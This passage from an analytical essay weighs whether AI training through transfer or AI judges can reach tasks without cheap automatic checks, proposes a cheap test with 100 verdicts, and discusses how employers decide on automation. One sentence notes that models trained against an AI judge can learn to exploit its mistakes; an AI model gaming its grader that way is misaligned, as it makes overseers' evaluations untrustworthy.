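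The claim that transfer or AI judges will cover tasks without cheap automatic checks has the least support. Transfer in small models was partial and sometimes negative, and models trained against an AI judge can learn to exploit its mistakes. The best reply is that these methods may not need to cover every task. A few thousand well-chosen examples can make a large difference, and people become competent without having their work graded millions of times. If AI speeds up AI research, it may find training methods that need much less feedback.

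Researchers could first test such a method cheaply by limiting a model to 100 verdicts on tasks that have good automatic checks and measuring how much it learns. They would still need experts to find out whether the method works as well on legal advice or management, where the verdicts are less reliable.

Part of the argument holds even if the claim about transfer and AI judges is wrong. AI could still transform software, mathematics and parts of AI research while much other work changed slowly, as in the core and periphery that Farboodi and colleagues describe. But even if all three premises are true, they don't determine when employers will automate. A hospital might keep people in charge of decisions that AI makes well because it is liable for mistakes. A firm might automate decisions that AI makes badly if it bears little of the resulting harm.
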